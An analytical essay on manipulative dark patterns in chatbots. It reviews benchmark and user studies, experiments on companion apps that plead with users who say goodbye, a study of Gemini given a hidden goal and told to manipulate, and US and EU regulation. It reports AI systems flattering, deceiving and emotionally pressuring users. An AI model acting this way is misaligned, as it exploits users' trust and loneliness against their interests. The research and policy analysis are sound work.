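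In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, ten categories and nearly 40 newer models. The average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. Anthropomorphism fell to between 2% and 4%, but user retention stayed at 72% to 75%. The lower average does not prove that models improved, because the prompts and categories changed and the researchers excluded refusals. The user retention result is more informative because the rate stayed high with both new prompts and newer models. Two further categories covered models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In about 27% of tests, these models used misleading arguments in that reasoning or presented it in a way that made the answer seem more reliable than it was.

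### Are these still dark patterns?

Brand bias easily fits the original definition of a dark pattern because it steers users towards the developer's own products. Harmful generation doesn't fit, because a chatbot that writes an article in praise of starvation diets is doing what the user asked. This is a safety failure, but the chatbot isn't steering the user, though the article could influence other people who read it. Kran and colleagues place harmful generation and anthropomorphism outside Brignull's original list.

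Sycophancy and anthropomorphism are harder to classify. Flattery may bring users back, which benefits the company, but it often changes what people believe without steering them to any particular choice. Many users like it, and the company may not have intended it. Shi and colleagues drop intent from their definition because, they argue, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was designed.

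That is sensible for studying effects on users, but it leaves open who benefits. A companion that claims to be lonely when its user tries to cancel a subscription is using anthropomorphism as a dark pattern, but the same words may not be a dark pattern when they come from a character in a game the user chose to play. A benchmark that scores single replies cannot make this distinction, so its rates for these two categories are better read as rates of risky behaviour than of dark patterns.

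### What users notice

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read eleven scenarios with two possible replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral, and said whether either felt manipulative. Participants recognized unrequested product recommendations and simulated sexual or romantic intimacy most often, at 91%. Only 56% recognized needlessly long answers and 50% excessive flattery. In another scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming".

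These participants had a neutral reply for comparison and an interviewer asking about manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested 150 people who were busy planning a trip and researching a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. They could flag any reply they found manipulative, but four in five flagged none of the replies that contained a dark pattern. Participants flagged sycophancy 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time.

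Some participants also had a second program that warned them as soon as it detected a dark pattern. They followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% among people who got no warnings, although they were no better at flagging those recommendations. The 71.7% figure does not show how much the dark patterns influenced people, because no group received the same recommendations without them. The experiment shows that a timely warning can change what people do even if it doesn't help them spot the technique.

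### Saying goodbye to a companion

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, so the system can detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion chatbots, which are sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, respond to these goodbyes (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). They collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a prewritten goodbye.

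In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none. So a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them, whether or not anyone at the other five chose the manipulative replies.

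To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
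| Complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

People answered the last reply out of curiosity and the others out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again, and in 75% the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive dark patterns had a similar drawback.

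The experiment tested conversation without adaptation. Everyone in a group got the same first reply to their goodbye, so the results show how strongly a fixed sentence can work when it seems to come from someone. The experiment did not test how much more a system would gain by learning which sentence works on whom.

### Does manipulation work better than argument?

The largest test of manipulation itself comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group discussed the topic with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second group's chatbot had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent information. A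 third group read one-sided information cards.

The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and similar techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the one with only a hidden goal. Yet the two were about equally effective at changing people's views and getting them to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In finance, the instruction to manipulate helped on one of four measures. In health, it made people more likely to switch sides, while the other chatbot did no better than the cards at this and did worse than them at strengthening existing views.

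Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. They may backfire, or the chatbot may have used them when a person was already resisting. In either case, a test that recorded only whether people changed their minds would miss most of the difference in how the two policy chatbots behaved. The experiment could not expose people to serious harm, and the most they could lose was a small bonus, so it provides little evidence about someone in distress who has talked to the same AI companion for months.

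Hackenburg and colleagues compared sources of persuasive power in three experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

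Personalisation added much less, 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. The worked example with messages A and B showed a far larger benefit because it assumed that what persuades one group fails with the other. People seem to have responded to much the same arguments on these political issues.

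The chatbots without personal details could still adapt to what people told them during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds, not the full effect of adaptation. The result also does not settle how much profiles help. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others in which messages matched to readers' psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

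Hackenburg and colleagues found that offering facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy they tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, and it beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had earlier found that chatbots could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories by using evidence to answer their specific reasons for believing. Those chatbots tailored their replies closely to each person, but they did so by engaging the person's reasoning. Adapting to the listener can therefore improve an honest argument as well as make manipulation more effective.

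Whether an argument from evidence is honest depends on the evidence, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in the experiments lasted nine minutes on average. Someone who weighs each claim carefully in that time is using their reason, but has no realistic chance of checking them all.

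## Do the rules reach conversational AI?

Suppose Maria, an adult who lives alone, pays a monthly fee for a companion chatbot. One evening she types that she is going to cancel. The chatbot replies that she is the only person it has and begs her to stay a little longer. She chats for another half hour and doesn't cancel that month, although she could have done so in two clicks from the settings menu. Nobody at the company wrote the plea, and another customer who typed the same message would have received a different reply.

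A law can help Maria only if it covers the plea and if somebody can prove whatever that law requires.

### The FTC and California

If Maria lives in the United States, the FTC could argue that the plea deceives her because it implies that the software is lonely. The company would answer that she knows she is talking to software. The FTC would then need evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable customers half believe such claims and that the belief affects whether they keep paying. The FTC could also argue that the plea is unfair, but Maria could have avoided another monthly fee by clicking the button. The fee is also a small loss, although small losses to very many people can add up to a substantial injury. The working button probably also satisfies ROSCA's requirement of a simple way to cancel. A ROSCA case would be stronger if customers could cancel only by asking the chatbot.

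In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can demand such answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry creates no new duties and concentrates on minors, so it doesn't directly help Maria, but it shows that the agency can obtain internal records that no customer could.

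California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

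None of this prohibits the plea. Maria is an adult and already knows that the chatbot is artificial. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use, which might have covered her case, but legislators removed that clause before passing the law.

### The free-speech objection

Any American law against such pleas would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts usually strike down laws that single out speech for its content, unless the government shows that they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A ban on emotional appeals by chatbots looks like such a law, since a novelist or a lonely friend is free to write the same words to Maria. The usual reply is that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and that a plea that keeps a customer paying is commercial speech. That reply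 is persuasive when Maria is cancelling a subscription, but less so when she is only saying good night.

The leading ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.ai in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and users' right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas and expressions in it.

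The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The ruling's distinction between design and expression is still useful to lawmakers. A rule about what a company rewards in training is easier to defend as a rule about design than a list of sentences a chatbot must not write. A court could still strike down such a rule, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a social network's choices about what to show in its feeds can be expression.

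### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

If Maria lives in the EU, the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces could apply, but only if her companion is an online platform, meaning a service that stores material for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. A companion that writes only to Maria does not disseminate anything to the public. An app with a public gallery of characters made by users might count as a platform for the gallery, but it is doubtful that the ban would then extend to private chats. Even if it did, the company could argue that the plea is exempt from the ban because the UCPD already covers it.

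OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a very large search engine. Designation brings duties to assess and reduce risks, but the ban on manipulative interfaces does not apply to search engines.

Article 5 of the AI Act applies whether or not the system is a platform. It has been in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To use its ban on manipulation against Maria's companion, an authority would have to establish four things:

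1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect was to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore took a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, "purposefully" manipulative techniques include those that a system has picked up in training, for instance because human ratings rewarded them. A plea that nobody wrote could therefore still qualify. The second and third conditions would require evidence about what customers do when the chatbot simply says goodbye, which the company can collect much more easily than an outsider.

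The requirement to show significant harm is the greatest obstacle. Losing half an hour or one month's fee is unlikely to qualify. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, harm can accumulate over time, so an authority could rely on a pattern of pleas that kept someone isolated for a year. It would then have to show that the pleas contributed to the isolation, even though the person may already have been lonely when they started using the chatbot.

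Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the guidelines, loneliness does not count as such a situation because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it could still fall under the ban on manipulation. Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

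Regulators can penalize companion apps without showing that the apps manipulated anyone. In 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million because it lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU law that best fits Maria's case today is the UCPD, whose general test covers any commercial practice likely to distort an average consumer's decisions. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing it with the Digital Fairness Act (DFA). The existing framework predates subscription-based digital services and the attention economy, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal keeps the UCPD's substance and adds a chapter on digital fairness. It would also be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The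 European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. If they agree on a text, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

These are the provisions most relevant to Maria.

| Provision | What it would do | Would it help Maria? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(3) | Treat continued use of a service as a transactional decision | Yes. Her extra half hour would count even if she paid nothing for it |
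| Article 5(3) | Recognise vulnerability caused by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Perhaps after a bereavement, but ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough |
| Article 10(1) | Ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | Probably |
| Article 10(2) and Annex I | Ban ten listed dark patterns in all circumstances | Possibly, depending on how authorities read the list |
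| Article 17 | Require an off switch for addictive features | Only if she uses it |
| Article 29 | Ban conduct that undermines the digital fairness rules | Yes, if the chatbot begged her not to use the off switch |

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 10 borrows the wording of the DSA's ban but applies it to every trader with an online interface, so it no longer matters whether an AI companion is a platform. It is less clear whether the ban on "operating" a manipulative interface covers sentences that a model generates. It should, because the company chose the model, its instructions and its training, and the conversation is most of what the customer sees. Parliament and the Council could settle this by saying so in the text.

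The blacklist is less suited to conversation. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, it has 62 entries, ten of which are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that tells Maria she is making a terrible mistake comes close to presenting refusal as the wrong choice, but "I'll miss you" is harder to match to an entry.

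Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add patterns to this part of the list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital services. For chatbots, the Commission could add, for example, "emotional appeals in response to a request to leave", which describes the situation regardless of the exact words used.

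The proposal does less about messages tailored to people's weaknesses. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban is missing from the article on personalised advertising.

The Commission could investigate serious cases that affect consumers across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities handle these cases today, and they interpret the rules differently.

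### An off switch for companionship

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily visits and certain AI interactions. A leaked draft included AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong interaction, according to the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). The main duty would be to let users turn such features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the proposed KIDS Act, which concerns children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

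The lobby group European Digital Rights (EDRi) had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which called for turning off by default any features that encourage people to spend time or money. The Commission considered and rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, thinks the result will repeat the failure of cookie banners, in which companies turned a right to refuse into a series of tiresome choices and people came to blame the law. Ströbele Romero makes the same comparison in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026).

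The comparison with cookie banners is only partly right, because a banner interrupts people who want to read a page, while an off switch can stay in a settings menu. The greater danger is that hardly anybody will find the switch. Most people would probably keep whatever setting they are given, as they do with pensions, so EDRi is right that the default matters more than the switch.

Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what consumers in general want, because people chose whether to respond and the figure excludes those who opposed action.

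The Commission's worry about consumers' experience is more convincing for companions than for autoplay. Maria is paying for a simulated relationship, so turning it off by default would turn off the product. But she did not ask for a chatbot that begs when she leaves, and the wellbeing app in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues let people leave without manipulation. A better rule would leave the companion's ordinary warmth on and ban pleas to stay, or at least turn them off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the text to state that offering an off switch does not excuse a design that Article 10 would otherwise prohibit.

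ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category. It says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading books or watching television. The point about evidence is a good reason to avoid the word "addictive", but a right to turn a feature off doesn't depend on whether it causes addiction. The vague terms matter more once a company can be fined, because it has to know beforehand which features need an off switch.

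The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would go further if Maria were 15. AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general conversational chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for dependency that may appear only after months of use.

### When the chatbot can also buy things

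Articles 26 and 27 of the DFA deal with software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, users first using such an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent buy without asking. Article 27 relaxes the duty to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated.

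Suppose Maria lets her companion order groceries without asking her. If a supermarket pays the companion's maker a commission, the companion must tell her and wait for her approval, even though she has set it to order without asking. The law firm describes this as a duty of loyalty, an agent's obligation to put the person it acts for first. The rule gives companies a reason to avoid such payments, because an agent without conflicts of interest can complete the order without waiting for approval.

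The rule is also unusually easy to enforce. An authority can find the payment in the company's accounts and check whether the agent asked for approval, without deciding whether its recommendation manipulated Maria. But Article 26 doesn't apply to a companion that only talks, even though its maker has an interest in keeping her subscribed.

### Broad standards or better access?

According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued during the consultation on the DFA that no new law was needed because existing EU law already addressed these harms. Some advocates of stricter regulation want new broad standards. EDRi, for example, asked for a "structural fairness duty", while DSA Observatory (2026) saw the DFA as an opportunity to blacklist unacceptable manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs.

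Broad standards depend on a practice's likely effect, so they cover a sentence a model wrote as well as a button a designer drew. That coverage is a sound argument for them, and it is why the UCPD's general test already fits Maria's case better than laws written specifically for platforms or AI. A list of forbidden phrases would be out of date as soon as the model reworded its plea.

Even when the rules cover a chatbot, an authority would still have to show how often it pleads with users, and with which ones. Maria can take a screenshot, but the company can call that reply a rare mistake. Unlike Amazon's customers, she may be the only person who saw those words.

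Officials could answer the first of these questions by sending the same goodbye hundreds of times from test accounts, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. If a chatbot answers 5% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, 20 independent tests have a 36% chance of finding no plea (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). With 100 tests, the chance is below 1%.

Testing works less well when the system adapts to each person. The same 5% could mean that the chatbot pleads with the loneliest tenth of its users half the time and never with anyone else. Officials would then find nothing with new test accounts, however many they opened. They could give the accounts invented histories of loneliness, but they would have to guess which details triggered the behaviour.

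Conversation logs would show what happened to real users and let an authority compare how many people stayed after a plea with how many stayed after an ordinary goodbye. The comparison would be fair only if the company varied the replies at random, because otherwise the chatbot might plead mostly with people who were already inclined to stay. Logs from a companion chatbot may also contain very private messages, so an authority should start with samples from which the company has removed names and other identifying details, or have the company run the analysis under supervision.

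Inspecting training objectives is less intrusive. If a company rewarded its model for long conversations or renewed subscriptions, that would be evidence comparable to Amazon's test records, and it would help explain why a model pleads with users to stay when nobody wrote the plea. The absence of such a reward would prove much less, because a model trained only on users' ratings can also learn to flatter users and press them to stay.

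Some legal scholars would change what an authority has to prove. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a general duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data and trust against their interests. In Maria's case, an authority would then have to prove that the company had put its revenue ahead of her wish to leave, but not that she had suffered significant harm. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a closely related proposal in 2019, arguing that companies whose profits depend on holding people's attention cannot be loyal to both their users and their shareholders.

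That objection is strong against a general duty, because a companion chatbot company gains from every month a customer stays, including the months she enjoys. A narrower duty would be easier to apply. When a user says she wants to leave or cancel, the chatbot would have to help her do so and could not try to change her mind unless she asked. Officials could test this with scripted goodbyes and check a sample of user logs for cases the scripts miss. In the United States, a company would probably still challenge the duty as a restriction on speech, though its case would be weaker where the user was cancelling a paid subscription.
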